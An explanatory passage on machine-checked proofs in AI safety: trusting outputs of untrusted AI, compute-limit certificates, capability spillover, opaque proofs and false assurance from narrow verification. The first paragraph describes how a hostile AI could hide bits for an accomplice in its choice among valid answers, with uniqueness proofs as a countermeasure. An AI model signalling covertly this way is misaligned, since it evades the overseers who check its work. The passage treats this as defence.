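Provers also let people use answers from AI systems they don't trust. An engineer could accept a chip design that comes with a proof that it meets the specification. A hostile system might still hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,024 designs all meet the specification, choosing one can convey ten bits of information to an accomplice. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few engineering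 problems have exactly one solution, but a more detailed specification can reduce the number of valid solutions.

Proofs could also help rivals cooperate. Two countries that agree to limit the computing power used to train AI might accept a certificate that a data centre stayed below the limit, without showing each other their software. This depends on secure hardware that both sides trust, and developing it would be a substantial project.

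Research on provers can also make AI more capable in general. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to limit this by training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it. By 2026, however, many of the strongest provers were general language models connected to Lean, so progress in theorem proving had become hard to separate from progress in general capability. The extra risk is difficult to estimate. There is little evidence that formal training improves planning or everyday judgment, and companies would be building more capable models anyway.

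Machine-checked proofs may also encourage people to rely on things that nobody understands. This is mostly a loss to mathematics when the proof is of a theorem, but it could be dangerous when the proof is about a power grid. If an AI designed a grid controller and proved in ten million lines that it met its specification, engineers could be confident in that result but might have no idea how the controller would behave if a storm broke one of the proof's assumptions, or how to repair it.

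The greatest harm may be false assurance, as when people call software "verified" after proving only one property of it. A company could prove that its AI agent never leaves a sealed-off environment and advertise the agent as safe, although the proof would not cover the advice it gives to users. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but warns that it does not replace other work on AI safety. Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring companies to publish the specification and the model's assumptions with every safety claim based on a proof, because a proof checker cannot assess whether either is adequate.
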